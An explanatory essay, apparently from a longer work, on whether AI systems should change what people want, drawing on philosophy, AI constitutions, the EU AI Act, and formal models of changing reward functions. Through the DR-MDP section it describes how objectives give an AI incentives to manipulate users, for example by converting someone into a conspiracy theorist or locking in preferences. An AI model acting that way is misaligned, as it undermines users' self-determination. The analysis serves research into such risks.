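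The programmers would still have to choose a starting procedure. Yudkowsky acknowledged that different reasonable procedures might settle on different results, each best by its own standard, and he accepted any of them as long as people ended up somewhere good to live. That condition is a substantive moral judgment, and the programmers would have to make it before the AI had extrapolated anything.

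They might also want to inspect the result before letting the AI act on it. The essay discusses appointing a broad-minded person as a "Last Judge" to look at the outcome and answer yes or no. But Yudkowsky was sure that even a very good future would contain something that horrifies people today, and he asked whether the past should have a veto over the future. A judge from 1800 who vetoed everything horrifying would have vetoed interracial marriage. Yet the judge would have to veto some things to be any protection against the cruelty pill.

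Yudkowsky recommended that people show much more restraint. In everyday life, he thought, a helpful person shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering in each other's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should defer to him. Under this rule, a friend could give Fred box B, but couldn't claim to be acting on the dog-kicker's deeper wishes while the dog-kicker protested. A friend who stepped in anyway would have to admit to protecting the dogs for their own sake.

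### How the change came about

Nora Ammann asks how people's values changed rather than where they would end up. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of blog posts, she argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate value change. The term "legitimate" comes from political philosophy, where it often describes how a government came to power or makes decisions. A person can acquire bad values by a legitimate process, just as a legitimate government can pass bad laws.

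Two of Ammann's characters come to love jazz. Daniel finds it so boring that he falls asleep at a concert, but he suspects he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening attentively, struggles at first, and gradually comes to love it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Both end up with the same harmless taste, so if something is wrong with Elsa's change but not with Daniel's, it must be how the change happened.

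Ammann's criterion is self-determination, which depends on how far the person directs the change and can slow, stop or redirect it as it happens. Daniel could have given up on jazz at any time. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings with the cult freely, but its methods then undermined her ability to leave. Daniel also had what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls a proleptic reason. He vaguely sensed a value that he couldn't yet fully appreciate, and was trying to appreciate it better.

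A third character, Finley, becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommendation algorithm shows Finley video after video about its joys. Nobody drugged or threatened Finley, who could have stopped watching. But Finley had no prior interest in jazz, and the company designed its algorithm mainly to make money. Ammann concludes that this change is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate, and offers self-determination as a starting point rather than a complete account.

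The criterion gives plausible verdicts on the pills. Slipping the jigsaw pill into the cello player's tea would be illegitimate, however much she liked jigsaws afterwards. If she chose to take the pill herself, she would start the change but couldn't slow or redirect it afterwards. An antidote might not help, because someone who has taken the cruelty pill could reverse the change but would no longer want to. The ability to change course protects people only while they still have some of the values that might lead them to use it. Daniel's slow method is safer partly because he keeps most of his old values along the way.

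The criterion doesn't rule out everything we would want to condemn. Someone could go to dogfights for several weeks, suspecting that there was something in them to appreciate, and come to love them just as Daniel came to love jazz. The process would be equally self-determined. Because legitimacy concerns only the process, Ammann can call this change legitimate and the resulting values bad. But an agent acting for the person would need a reason other than illegitimacy not to buy tickets to the dogfights.

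### Two ways to go wrong

Ammann's two risks pull an AI's designers in opposite directions. An AI causes illegitimate change if it does better at its task by altering what people want. An assistant that guesses what someone wants for dinner could, without any plan to harm them, improve its guesses by narrowing their tastes until they always asked for a burger and fries. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop version of the argument, adds that AI systems are becoming more able to influence how people's values develop.

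Blocking legitimate change is easier to overlook. Ammann draws here on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse. When people measure something they value, they pay more attention to what the measure captures and less to everything else. Students who concentrate on their grades may stop noticing whether they are curious about the subject, which makes them less likely to discover that the grades leave something out. Similarly, people who read a stack of job applications sometimes realise that they want a different kind of colleague from the one they advertised for. An AI that ranks the applications by the original criteria won't revise those criteria, and the better it ranks the applications, the less likely anyone is to see one that would have changed their minds.

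Fixing an AI's target to what people wanted on a particular date has a serious drawback. If Daniel's assistant had served the tastes he had when he fell asleep at the concert, it would have steered him away from jazz. Ammann compares a society that did this systematically to an authoritarian one. The comparison seems fair if the assistant controls what Daniel can find, but exaggerated if he can ignore its suggestions.

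### Objections to self-determination

A reader of the sequence objected that an illegitimate change might be acceptable if the person would approve of it both now and after full extrapolation, but it works only if they can't stop halfway. The reader compared this to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping in the middle would be dangerous. Ammann found the example appealing, but doubted that each person has a single extrapolated self to consult, or that anyone could find out what it would approve of. Ammann accepted that requiring legitimacy means giving up some good results, but thought that abandoning the requirement would risk much worse ones. The requirement would, for example, forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the button somehow preserved everyone's control over the change.

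Another reader denied that people's real values should change at all. On this view, people may revise their opinions about how to organise society, but these opinions serve deeper values, including values about how to revise opinions, and nobody should want to lose those deeper values. Like other attempts to find something stable beneath changing desires, this view faces the difficulty that few people can say what their deepest values are. If they could, the test would be whether the change was acceptable according to those values, which raises the problem of Ord's chain again.

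A third reader worried that powerful people have always shaped others' values for selfish ends, for example by stirring up jingoism or teaching people to prize professional success. Ammann agreed and said that nobody can escape their ideological surroundings, though some processes give people a better chance of occasionally seeing past them. This makes self-determination a matter of degree. Daniel's suspicion that he was missing something may have come from growing up among people who admired jazz, and other people had also shaped the self that directed his weeks of listening.

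In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew raises a more general difficulty. Immanuel Kant held that people are autonomous only if their preferences arise from the will itself. Most later philosophers allow outside influences, as long as people would endorse the resulting preferences on reflection. But what people would endorse may change along with their preferences, so we have to say when the endorsement must hold. If it must hold while they have the preferences, an addict who endorses the addiction counts as autonomous, and so does Elsa. If it must hold beforehand, many people who come to love a child they adopted don't count as autonomous, because they wouldn't have endorsed their new preferences before adopting.

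Ammann's criterion avoids this problem by looking at the process of change rather than at approval before or after it. The person the government tricked into adopting a child didn't direct the change, so their later approval doesn't make it legitimate. Someone who freely decides to adopt is a harder case. They can't easily stop becoming devoted to the child, and it would be awful if they could return the child whenever they felt their values shifting. This change is surely legitimate, so people don't always need to be able to turn back for a change to count. It may be enough that they understood what they were getting into and that nobody manipulated them.

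Pettigrew also asks whether autonomy belongs to a whole person or to each of that person's successive selves. Someone who wants to spend only five minutes on social media can install an app that logs them off. The app takes away the option the later self wants most, but it may help the whole person run their life as they wish. The same question arises on the hanging bridge, where the person at one end commits the person in the middle. Ammann's criterion requires that people be able to change course, but doesn't specify which self should decide.

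### C. S. Lewis on those who shape values

Self-determination also assumes a self that can already choose, which a baby doesn't have. Parents and teachers have to give children some values before the children can choose any. In his 1940s book *The Abolition of Man*, the novelist and Christian apologist C. S. Lewis discussed what makes this acceptable. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith analyses the book in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*.

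C. S. Lewis believed in an objective morality, which he called the Tao, and thought that cultures everywhere had recognised it. He compared teachers who believe in it, and are subject to the standards they pass on, to grown birds teaching young ones to fly. A Roman father who tells his son that it is sweet and seemly to die for his country is teaching in this way if he believes it. If he doesn't believe it but thinks it would be useful for his son to, he is more like a poultry-keeper, who shapes the birds for purposes they know nothing about.

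C. S. Lewis then imagined a generation with enough scientific power to give its descendants whatever values it liked. A small group within it, the Conditioners, would decide what everyone after them cared about. They would regard conscience as something they could manufacture, and so would have no standard left for choosing. They couldn't appeal to duty, because they would be deciding whether future people should have a sense of duty at all. As Lewis put it, "Duty itself is up for trial: it cannot also be the judge." He expected them to fall back on their own impulses, which would then determine everyone else's values.

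Part of this argument resembles Yudkowsky's point that an extrapolation can't start from nothing. But C. S. Lewis concluded that only a belief in objective value could prevent tyranny, whereas Yudkowsky thought the extrapolation could start from the values people already have.

Carlsmith sides with Yudkowsky here. Even if the absence of an objective morality would be terrible, that is no evidence that there is one. And people can use their values to decide which values to keep. Someone with the power to stop loving joy and start loving cruelty can refuse, because they love joy and don't want to create a cruel world. C. S. Lewis would object that they are judging their values by those same values. Carlsmith thinks this is unavoidable and not a confusion, as long as people don't imagine they are consulting something beyond themselves. That seems right, but a Conditioner who loved cruelty could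 reason the same way to keep loving it.

Carlsmith also argues that shaping someone's values need not enslave that person. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who wants only paperclips. You can divert it to a button that will create Bob, who loves joy and would be glad to exist. By diverting it, you decide what Bob will value, but you don't force him to do anything. He can think for as long as he likes and act on what he cares about. If you discovered that some powerful being had created you for the sake of your values, you would still be as free as before to quit your job.

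Creating Bob is very different from breaking into Alice's house and altering her brain until she resembles him. Alice already has values that conflict with the change. So the reply works best for people who don't exist yet, and Carlsmith doesn't think it settles what we may do to people who already exist. It also doesn't excuse every choice about who will exist, since a dictator who filled the future with happy, loyal copies of himself might still be a tyrant.

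Young children are somewhere between Alice and someone who doesn't exist yet. A parent who teaches a child to share might wonder whether the child is a follower of Ayn Rand at heart and would despise sharing on reflection. There may be no answer, because the child may not yet have any settled values for the parent to respect. Carlsmith thinks adults are partly unformed too, and that they shape each other through friendship, art and argument. If that is right, a rule against influencing people's values except in ways they already endorse would forbid much of ordinary life.

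Carlsmith offers no complete rule in its place, but suggests that it matters whether people consent to an interaction that might change their values, whether they understand what they are getting into, and whether they are free to refuse. It also matters how the influence works. Carlsmith is happy for others to present thought experiments in the hope of changing his moral views, but not for them to adjust his neurons directly. He doubts that moral realism would make much difference, since even if there were true values, it would be wrong to hold people down and reprogram them until they accepted those values.

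Carlsmith allows some exceptions. Suppose a Nazi is about to kill five children, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him with a dart that will permanently make him kind. Carlsmith thinks this is permissible, since it would be permissible to kill him. This is justified because the Nazi is about to murder someone, not because he has different values, so the same reasoning would not apply to a peaceful neighbour who likes collecting paperclips. It is less clear how it applies to Tom McCabe's case, in which someone has reprogrammed both killers and victims to like murder. An AI that changed the killers back would be defending people who now want to die. To justify this, the AI would have to rely on what the victims wanted before, or on the fact that someone changed what they wanted without asking them.

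Carlsmith's distinction between creating Bob and altering Alice also raises a question about AI systems. Current training repeatedly adjusts a system that already exists. If the system acquired its own values during training, and its interests mattered morally, further training might be more like altering Alice than creating Bob, although developers sometimes describe their work as creating an AI with good values.

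### Rules about the means of influence

Companies that train AI systems already have to decide which values to give them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, and plays a crucial role in training them. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the post announcing the current approach, Anthropic emphasises that the constitution explains the company's intentions and reasons. Anthropic says that by "good values" the constitution means care and practical wisdom, not a fixed set of correct values. A developer that explains its reasons is acting more like C. S. Lewis's grown birds than his poultry-keeper, though a model in training can't walk away from the lesson as Daniel could.

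The constitution generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, because rules can go wrong in situations that nobody foresaw. It makes exceptions where mistakes would be very serious, where judgment might not be robust enough, and where people would have an incentive to manipulate a model that lacked firm commitments. The first two reasons apply strongly to changing what people want. The change may be hard to reverse, and an AI that judged case by case might persuade itself that people would be grateful later. Self-determination comes in degrees, which makes it hard to turn into a strict rule, so it is easier to forbid particular means of influence.

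OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, took this approach in its 2025 versions. It told the assistant not to steer users to pursue its own agenda, and gave psychological manipulation and concealing relevant facts as examples of steering. These are methods of influence, but the rule also depends on whose agenda the assistant is pursuing. Yudkowsky's imaginary AI aimed only to give the programmer what the programmer wanted.

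Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, turns a similar idea into law. It bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the technique distorts people's behaviour, or aims to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation.

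These conditions make the ban narrower than Ammann's criterion. An AI that used subliminal messages to give people a taste for vegetable juice would undermine their self-determination, but would probably be legal under the ban because the new taste does them no significant harm. Finley's jazz videos would probably be legal too, because they did no significant harm and nobody deceived Finley. The ban also covers only harm to people, so if an AI secretly trained its users to enjoy kicking dogs, a prosecutor would have to show that the users or other people were harmed.

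## What an AI should optimise when it can change preferences

Even after banning certain means of influence, developers have to decide what an AI should aim for when it chooses among the remaining actions. Most current training methods give an AI system a single reward function, a rule that scores what the system does. If the scores come from people whose preferences change, someone has to choose whether to use the preferences people started with, the ones they have now or the ones they will end up with. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) modelled this choice mathematically and compared eight ways to make it. They found that each one either gives the AI a reason to influence people in ways that seem wrong or is so cautious that the AI often cannot act.

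### A reward function for each state of mind

The model extends the Markov decision process, the standard way to describe a task in reinforcement learning. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states the world can be in and a set of actions the AI can take. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the AI's action. A reward function R(s, a, s′) scores each step, in which action a takes the world from state s to state s′. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total score over a horizon of H steps.

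The Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes anything that affects how they evaluate what the AI does, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition rule now covers the next cognitive state as well as the next state of the world, so the AI's actions can change both. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, which can score any step, including steps when the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, a person can say while sober how they want to be treated by friends when drunk, and may say something else once they are drunk.

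A cognitive state includes much more than a person's values. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available technique would infer from that person's feedback at the time. Such techniques also pick up hunger, biases and passing temptations, so the model does not distinguish the lottery player who has learned the winning number from the drinker who has taken the juice pill. The researchers doubt that anyone will find a single true reward function beneath the changing ones, even if one exists.

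### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, in which case he stays in his natural state or returns to it. Bob scores the AI's actions as follows:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

(The scores for doing nothing come from a second example, described below, which Carroll and colleagues say is mathematically identical.)

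The best policy under natural Bob's reward function is never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he has already become a conspiracy theorist, while the best policy under converted Bob's is always to show them. This makes Bob's case a clear example of normative ambiguity, where no policy is best under the reward functions of all the cognitive states that the person could reach.

One natural suggestion is to score each step by the cognitive state that Bob is in at the time, since he is the one living through it. This is called real-time reward. If the AI does nothing throughout, the total over H steps is 10H. If it shows conspiracy theories throughout, natural Bob scores the first step at −100 and converted Bob scores each later one at 100, so the total is

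−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200.

Over two steps, doing nothing wins by 20 to 0. Over three steps, converting Bob wins by 100 to 30, and its lead grows by 90 with every further step. (If doing nothing scored 0 for natural Bob, two steps would be a tie and conversion would still win from three.)

Real-time reward therefore creates an influence incentive here. In the model, an objective creates one if every best policy makes the person's cognitive states develop differently than if the AI did nothing. This definition includes side effects, so an AI rewarded only for behaving randomly would have an influence incentive if that behaviour happened to change people, even though it would gain nothing from the change itself.

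Under real-time reward, natural Bob could prevent his conversion over 1,000 steps only by scoring the first step below −89,900, and a longer horizon would require an even lower score. This is a problem for anyone who defends real-time reward by saying that Bob would have scored becoming a conspiracy theorist much lower than −100 if it were really so bad for him. Carroll and colleagues compare adjusting scores in this way to strategic voting. If natural Bob can do it to get his way, converted Bob can too, and the numbers on both sides will grow without limit.

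Real-time reward looks even worse in another example. In their original cognitive state, a person scores doing nothing at 5 and influence at 0. Influence puts them in a new state, in which they score doing nothing at 25 and further influence at 20. Both versions of the person would rather the AI did nothing. But over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. An AI maximising real-time reward should therefore go against what both versions prefer, because the person scores both options higher once influenced.

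The scores are evaluations of what the AI does, and the same score may mean different things in different states of mind. If they instead measured happiness on a common scale, someone might accept this result, as some desire theorists would accept that the cello player's pill is good for her. When every version of the person agrees, it seems better to go by what they agree on.

### Eight objectives

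The other main example, which Carroll and colleagues adapted from Parfit, is a reluctant poet called Derek. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life and score each step of it at −10.

The table shows each objective's formula and what its best policy does in the two cases. R(θ, t) is the score that someone in cognitive state θ gives to step t. The person's state is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t and θ_H at the end. Under each objective, the AI maximises the expected value of the sum.

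| Objective | What the AI maximises | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(θₜ, t) | Converts him, if H > 2 | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | Σ R(θ_H, t) | Converts him | Makes him a poet until the last step |
| Initial reward | Σ R(θ₀, t) | Keeps him in whichever state he starts in | Makes him a poet |
| Natural-shifts reward | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ if the AI does nothing) × R(θ, t) | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
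| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(θₜ, t), using only policies under which θ develops as if the AI did nothing | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | R(θₜ, t) for the present step only | Keeps him in whichever state he is in | Makes him a poet |
| Privileged reward | Σ R(θ\*, t), for one chosen state θ\* | Depends on θ\* | Depends on θ\* |
| ParetoUD | Any policy that no version of the person scores below doing nothing, and that nobody could improve for one version without making it worse for another | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

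Final reward relies on hindsight. People are often better judges of an experience once it is over, because they have learned from it. But this objective ignores what they thought before the AI influenced them, so it gives the AI even more freedom than real-time reward does. It favours converting Bob even over a single step, because converted Bob looks back on that step and scores it at 100. In Derek's case, the best policy is to keep him writing until the last step and then stop encouraging him, apparently so that he regains his old ambition in time to look back on his poetry with approval.

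Carroll and colleagues think that common training methods loosely resemble some of these objectives. A recommender system that learns from clicks as they happen comes close to optimising real-time reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a chatbot's answers after reading them, which is closer to final reward because an answer may have changed the reader's mind by the time they judge it.

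Initial reward uses a person's preferences at the start and ignores later changes, like the repair in Yudkowsky's programmer example that held the AI's target constant. This is meant to remove the AI's reason to create new preferences, since it gains nothing from them. Derek's case shows how this can fail. His initial preferences favour a life as a poet, so the AI gets him to live that life, which turns him against it. The AI keeps encouraging him to write because it is still scored by the ambition he has lost. By his current preferences, he loses another 10 points at every step, and the example's numbers can easily be changed to make him as unhappy as you like.

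Optimising initial reward can also lock in a person's preferences. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences. The policy that scores best is then to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he returned to his natural state and wanted the AI to stop, it would convert him again. Relearning his preferences every few months might not help, because the AI would have kept them the same.

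In a cooperative cooking game, a robot can lock in a player's preferences by getting in their way. The player can put onions in pots or serve plates of soup, and comes to enjoy whichever they do. The variable θ measures how much they prefer onions, from 0 to 1. Each onion they deliver moves θ halfway to 1, and each plate moves it halfway to 0. Suppose the player at first cares only about plates (θ = 0) and picks up an onion because it is on their way. Delivering it would raise θ to 0.5, so a robot that maximised initial reward would have a reason to block them. A robot that maximised real-time reward would instead have a reason to stop them serving plates. Each serving takes three onions but only one plate, so a player who loved onions would have more to enjoy.

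Natural-shifts reward is meant to prevent lock-in by using the preferences people would have developed without the AI. If someone would have grown out of their conspiracy theories, it takes this into account. But it can't help people improve in ways they wouldn't have managed alone. It also has the same problem with Derek as initial reward, because without the AI he would have kept his ambition.

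Privileged reward treats one cognitive state as the correct one and uses its scores throughout. Coherent extrapolated volition is an example. If the state is well chosen, the AI will probably behave well, but the formula gives no guidance on how to choose it. The policy that serves the chosen state might also eliminate it. If the AI privileges Derek's ambitious state, it will make him a poet and his ambition will disappear.

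The remaining ways of avoiding bad influence restrict what the AI can do. Constrained real-time reward allows only policies that leave people's cognitive states to develop as they would have without the AI. An AI following it would leave Bob and Derek alone, but cognitive states include beliefs, so an AI tutor could teach people almost nothing that affected what they wanted. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy it recommends is doing nothing.

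ParetoUD is their own attempt to allow some influence without deciding which cognitive state is right. The letters "UD" stand for "unambiguous desirability". A policy π has this property if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every reachable θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total score by the reward function of state θ. The AI then has to choose a Pareto-efficient policy from those that qualify, which means one that nobody could improve by some version's scores without making it worse by another's. Taylor, for example, is stuck deciding whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI could talk Taylor into either career. The future cook and the future teacher would disagree about which is best, but all the versions of Taylor agree that staying stuck is worst, so ParetoUD allows the AI to help.

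Few cases are as easy as Taylor's. Natural Bob, for example, gives his highest score to doing nothing, so no other policy can satisfy the condition. The condition also gives a veto to every cognitive state the AI could produce, even if nobody would otherwise be in that state. If an AI could make someone enjoy cruelty, it would need that cruel version's approval before encouraging the person to be kinder. Excluding such versions would be sensible, but someone would have to decide which ones to exclude, and ParetoUD was meant to avoid that decision.

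### How far ahead the AI plans

Myopic reward counts only the present step, so the AI can't sacrifice anything now to make preferences easier to satisfy later. Researchers have disagreed about whether short horizons are safer. Carroll and colleagues proved a theorem about long horizons that helps explain why some researchers favour short ones.

Suppose an AI can permanently change a person's cognitive state, and the average real-time reward per step would eventually be higher after the change than it could ever be without it. If the AI plans far enough ahead, every optimal policy includes making the change.

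The theorem applies to finite DR-MDPs with two cognitive states, θ₀ and θ₁, in which the results of each action are certain. The person starts in θ₀, and a particular action moves them to θ₁ for good. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the long-run average reward per step under policy π, starting from world state s and cognitive state θ. Let s₀ be the starting state of the world, s₁ its state just after the influence, and N the set of policies that never produce θ₁. If there is a policy π and a positive number ε such that

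r̄(π, s₁, θ₁) − max r̄(ν, s₀, θ₀) > ε,

where the maximum is over all policies ν in N, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive for every sufficiently long horizon H.

The proof works because influencing the person takes a fixed number of steps and loses a fixed amount of reward. Over a long enough horizon, the total gain exceeds ε times the number of steps, so it eventually outweighs that loss. Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he returns to his natural state if the AI does nothing. If his conversion were permanent, the difference in averages would be 100 − 10 = 90, and the theorem would apply. It would also apply to a tutor that gave a student a lasting love of mathematics, since it doesn't depend on whether the influence is harmful.

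A longer planning horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, because an AI that plans over five steps can't carry out a plan that takes ten. It can also make influence worthwhile, as it does for Bob at three steps. But a longer horizon can also bring in later harms that a shorter one leaves out. Clickbait gets people's attention at once but leaves them disillusioned with the recommendations. A recommender system would choose it every time if it considered only the next click, but would avoid it if it looked further ahead. YouTube tried longer horizons partly for this reason.

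These effects can combine, as in an example where an AI must choose between influencing someone at every step and doing nothing at every step. Doing nothing scores 1 per step. Influence scores −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9 on the third, and 1 less on each step after that. Over five steps, influence scores less than doing nothing (4 to 5). It scores more over any horizon from six steps (10 to 6) to 15 (19 to 15), then less again over 16 (15 to 16). So neither shortening nor lengthening the horizon is always safer. A change that removes one kind of influence might also introduce another, for example if a recommender system that learned to avoid clickbait also learned to make its users addicted.

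It can even be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. A video site's system might look myopic because it chooses each video separately, picking the one with the highest predicted viewing time for the whole session. But those predictions depend on what the system will show next, and repeatedly retraining it on the results can gradually lead it to the same policy as a system that plans the whole session. Carroll and colleagues proved this under simplified assumptions, including accurate predictions.

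### The same mathematics with a different story

The second example with Bob's numbers is about Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which makes her energetic, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When she is tired, she scores nudges at −100 and the trainer doing nothing at 10. When she is energetic, she scores nudges at 100, including those she gets while tired, and the trainer doing nothing at −100.

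Many people would trust natural Bob over converted Bob but trust energetic Diana over tired Diana. If they are right, the AI should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. But the two cases have the same states, actions, transitions and scores, so any objective that uses only this information will recommend the same policy in both. This result is stronger than the failure of the eight objectives because it applies to every objective of this kind. You could reject the example by insisting that the trainer should respect Diana's wish to rest, but that would also rely on a judgment about Diana that isn't in the mathematics.

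Including the person's cognitive state in the state of the world does not determine which of the eight objectives the AI should optimise. An ordinary Markov decision process can represent any of them, if its states record everything that has happened so far and the AI receives the whole score at the end. But someone has to choose the objective before defining that score.

A richer description might separate the cases of Bob and Diana, who may differ in whether they understood what the AI was doing, whether they could have stopped it, and whether what it told them was true. The model leaves such things out unless they affect the scores. It also doesn't let people directly evaluate a move from one cognitive state to another, although Carroll and colleagues suggest adding this. Natural Bob could then object to his conversion itself as well as to the AI's actions, but converted Bob might welcome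 it. Someone would still have to choose between their judgments, or decide which facts about the process give one of them more authority.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers must either let an AI act only where the benefit is unambiguous, which often means it does nothing, or make difficult judgments about which influence is acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic because people often help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of how to treat changing preferences.

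### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Some research avoids the problem by assuming that people's underlying preferences are fixed. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies ways to influence the preferences people state during training so that they fit the model the training method uses to interpret them. It assumes each person has one true reward function, so this influence could make people's answers more informative without changing what they care about. That assumption may be reasonable for a short, well-defined task, but in Bob's case there is no single true reward function for the AI to learn.

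Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, and try to specify limits on how they do it. They divide a person's preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments connected with the person's identity, and abstract values. They also represent the person's beliefs separately. Under their proposal, an AI would maximise an estimate of the person's well-being over time, subject to these constraints:

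| Constraint | What it requires | Formal condition |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The layers of preference should not conflict too much | Σ γᵗ × (conflict at time t) ≤ a set tolerance |
| Reflective endorsement | At the end, the person should not reject what has happened | Dissatisfaction, judged from the final preferences, ≤ a set tolerance |
| Bounded influence | Preferences should stay close to where they would be under a baseline policy | Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and each Δ(t) ≤ δ |
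| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape preferences should not grow | Expected error at t + 1 ≤ error at t |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the AI is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open | None given |

In the first condition, γ is a number up to 1 that can give later conflicts less weight. In the third, Δ(t) is the distance at time t between the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy and under the baseline policy. B limits the total influence, and δ limits Δ(t) at any one time.

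The added detail matters in some cases. Epistemic integrity could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, since turning someone into a conspiracy theorist usually involves giving them false beliefs, while nudging someone to exercise need not. Requiring reflective endorsement would rule out Derek's change, since he ends up disliking life as a poet. But it wouldn't rule out Bob's conversion, because he approves of it by the end.

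The cruelty pill is harder to rule out. A person who takes it still knows that kicks hurt dogs, so they have made no factual error. If the pill is thorough enough, their layers of preference won't conflict, and they will endorse the result. Only bounded influence clearly applies, and whether it forbids the pill depends on how the formula measures distance between preferences. For it to do so, someone has to decide that a change from kindness to cruelty is much larger than one from disliking jazz to loving it.

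The formula for bounded influence also has odd consequences. Because it adds up the distance at every moment, a small but lasting change can use up more of the budget than a large, temporary one. If an AI moves someone's tastes by 0.1 for 100 steps, the total is 10, the same as for a change of 5 that lasts two steps. And because the formula compares expected preferences, changes in opposite directions can cancel out. If an AI were equally likely to push a moderate person to either political extreme, the average might not move, so the measured influence could be zero even though the person was certain to become an extremist. A different measure of distance could fix this, and Kanwal and Tran leave that choice open.

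Kanwal and Tran leave other choices open too, including the tolerances and the baseline policy. Doing nothing might be the right baseline for detecting manipulation, but it could preserve an addiction, and a human tutor might be a better baseline for an educational AI. They acknowledge that their framework still needs someone to judge which changes are improvements. It therefore doesn't remove the trade-off, but it does give developers several specific things to debate and measure.

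Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study lock-in across a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. In their model, a user's values V, the assistant's picture of those values M, and the values E that best suit the current social environment are all points in the same space. For a single user, leaving out other people and random variation, the equations are

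rate of change of V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)
rate of change of M = λ(V − M).

The assistant pulls the user towards its picture of them with strength α. The user also learns from the environment, at rate w, and the assistant updates its picture at rate λ. If the best values move at a steady speed v, the user ends up trailing behind them by a distance of

(α + λ)v ÷ (λw).

With the default settings of α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and v = 0.002, the user trails the rest of the world by 0.08, compared with 0.04 if the assistant had no pull. If α, the strength of that pull, rises to 0.5, the user trails by 0.24. But the distance between the user and the assistant's picture of them is v ÷ λ = 0.02 however strong the pull is. The user sees an assistant that understands them well, so they have no reason to stop using it, even though both trail the rest of the world. Tomašev and colleagues call this a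 trust trap.

They also simulated 1,000 pairs of users and assistants. After an extreme shift in the best values, a population with a weak pull (α = 0.1) adapted quickly, while one with a strong pull (α = 0.5) remained far behind and kept using its assistants. In another version of the model, society's norms respond to what people value. Lock-in then slows the whole society, because people's outdated values hold back the norms they would otherwise have adapted to.

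Unlike the DR-MDP examples, this shows that an assistant can hold people back without aiming to, and that the effects can spread through a society. But the main result depends on the model's assumption that the assistant can only pull people towards their past values. Under that assumption, a stronger pull is bound to slow people down when the best values move steadily. The model does not include an assistant that introduces someone to new ideas, or one like Bob's that gives them worse values than they had before.

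One way to reduce lock-in is for the assistant to update faster. If λ rises from 0.1 to 0.5 while α stays at 0.1, the user trails by only 0.048. The assistant does not need to know which values are best, but if it quickly adopts its user's current values, it will also adopt values that it caused. If it then acts to satisfy them, it may have the same incentive to influence the user as an AI that maximises real-time reward.

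Tomašev and colleagues also propose adaptive alignment, in which the assistant's pull weakens when the user's values are far from E and recovers once they have caught up. In their simulation, this frees the user to adapt after a sudden change. But the assistant has to know how far the user is from E, so someone has to specify the best values in advance, as with privileged reward. The model's best values are those that help people get on in their society. The researchers say that they are not making ethical claims and that resisting social change is sometimes a moral necessity. An abolitionist in a slave-owning society would have been far from E, so an adaptive assistant would have stopped supporting their convictions and left them to learn from their neighbours.

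## Evidence that AI systems change what people want

The formal models show how an AI could gain by changing people's preferences, but not how often AI systems do so. To find that out, researchers have to decide whether they are looking for changes in beliefs, desires or values, because each needs different tests.

Researchers can measure a change of belief by asking people how confident they are in a statement before and after using the AI. A change of opinion about a policy is harder to classify. Someone who comes to support a universal basic income may have learned that it costs less than they thought, while caring about poverty as much as before. To show a change of desire, researchers have to measure what people choose or want, and check that people haven't just learned something about the options, as the lottery player did. To show a change of values, they have to measure the standards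 people apply across many cases, including some that the AI never mentioned.

How long a change must last to count also depends on its kind. A belief can change how someone votes even if it lasts only an afternoon, but a standard has to last longer than that to be part of someone's value system. A few weeks seems a reasonable minimum, though there is no exact threshold.

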